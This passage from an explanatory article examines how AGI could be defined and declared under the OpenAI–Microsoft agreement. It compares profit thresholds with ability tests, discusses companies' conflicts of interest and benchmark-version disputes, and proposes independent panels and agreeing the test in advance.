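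But they first have to know which profit to measure. *Pathways to AGI* asks what it would mean for AGI to "generate" the money, and whether the AI itself must create new economic value. If a product's income minus its costs counts, reaching the threshold is mainly a matter of time. Based on revenue from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, the paper estimates that this might take about ten years. It could take longer, since revenue is larger than profit.

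Suppose 100 million customers each pay $240 a year for a chatbot, and running the business costs $14 billion a year. The company makes $10 billion in annual profit and reaches a total of $100 billion in ten years, even if the chatbot never improves. If it instead spent another $12 billion a year developing a much better model, it would lose $2 billion a year. A rival with an equally good model could also force it to cut prices. The better AI would then take longer to reach $100 billion in profit and count as AGI.

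The company's profit also depends on thousands of employees, who set prices, negotiate with chip manufacturers and persuade businesses to subscribe. In Suleyman's test, the agent has to do this work itself. An agent that passed would gain only $900,000, so earning $100 billion would take about 111,000 passes. But even one pass would be better evidence of what an AI can do by itself than an AI company's profit.

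Forecasters already treat AGI in the contractual sense as a separate event from AGI as measured by an ability test. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* defines AGI as a score above 95% on the ten-domain ability test, which a system with no long-term memory could not reach. One event it lists as possibly happening first is OpenAI announcing that it has achieved AGI in the sense that matters legally for its agreement with Microsoft.

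#### Who should decide

If a declaration of AGI ends Microsoft's rights to new technology, OpenAI has a reason to declare it early and Microsoft has a reason to dispute it. *Pathways to AGI* warns that such a threshold may reward delay, vagueness about what systems can do and gradual changes in the definition. A profit threshold doesn't remove the conflict, because the company that keeps the accounts can affect when the threshold is reached by bringing forward or postponing a large investment. Aguilera Briones compares a definition of AGI written by a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

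AI executives already judge their own products favourably. Brockman suggested that Astra might be the first AGI, though Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. *Pathways to AGI* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has also suggested that some commercial models have reached a kind of AGI, on the grounds that Claude can code about as well as the company's top engineers.

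Such remarks carry little risk when no money depends on them. But a company could settle either Metaculus question without an outside test, because a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that it meets the criteria is enough for both. Brockman's remark doesn't qualify, because he didn't say that Astra had met the four criteria.

Rivals can also have a stake in whether a system is judged to be AGI. Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, claims in a lawsuit that GPT-4 and two later versions had already reached a form of AGI. If a court agreed, its ruling could affect which OpenAI technology Microsoft was entitled to use.

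*Pathways to AGI* reports that the partnership requires independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. This is an improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone, but the experts still need a test. A panel that agreed with Chen and colleagues that current language models are already generally intelligent would approve a declaration that a panel that agreed with Marcus would reject on the same evidence. If the contract doesn't specify the test, the companies will argue over who sits on the panel.

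The companies could copy the Kurzweil and Kapor committee, with one member for each side and one neutral member. They could also agree on the test, the pass mark and the permitted harness when they sign the contract, before either knows which result it will want.

A contract that defines AGI by a test score would need to name the test's version and who runs it. Business Standard reports a score of 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, from figures OpenAI published, while Snorkel AI's results for version 1.1 of the same benchmark give 42.6%. If a contract set the threshold at 50% without those details, OpenAI could claim a pass and Microsoft a failure, each citing a published score.
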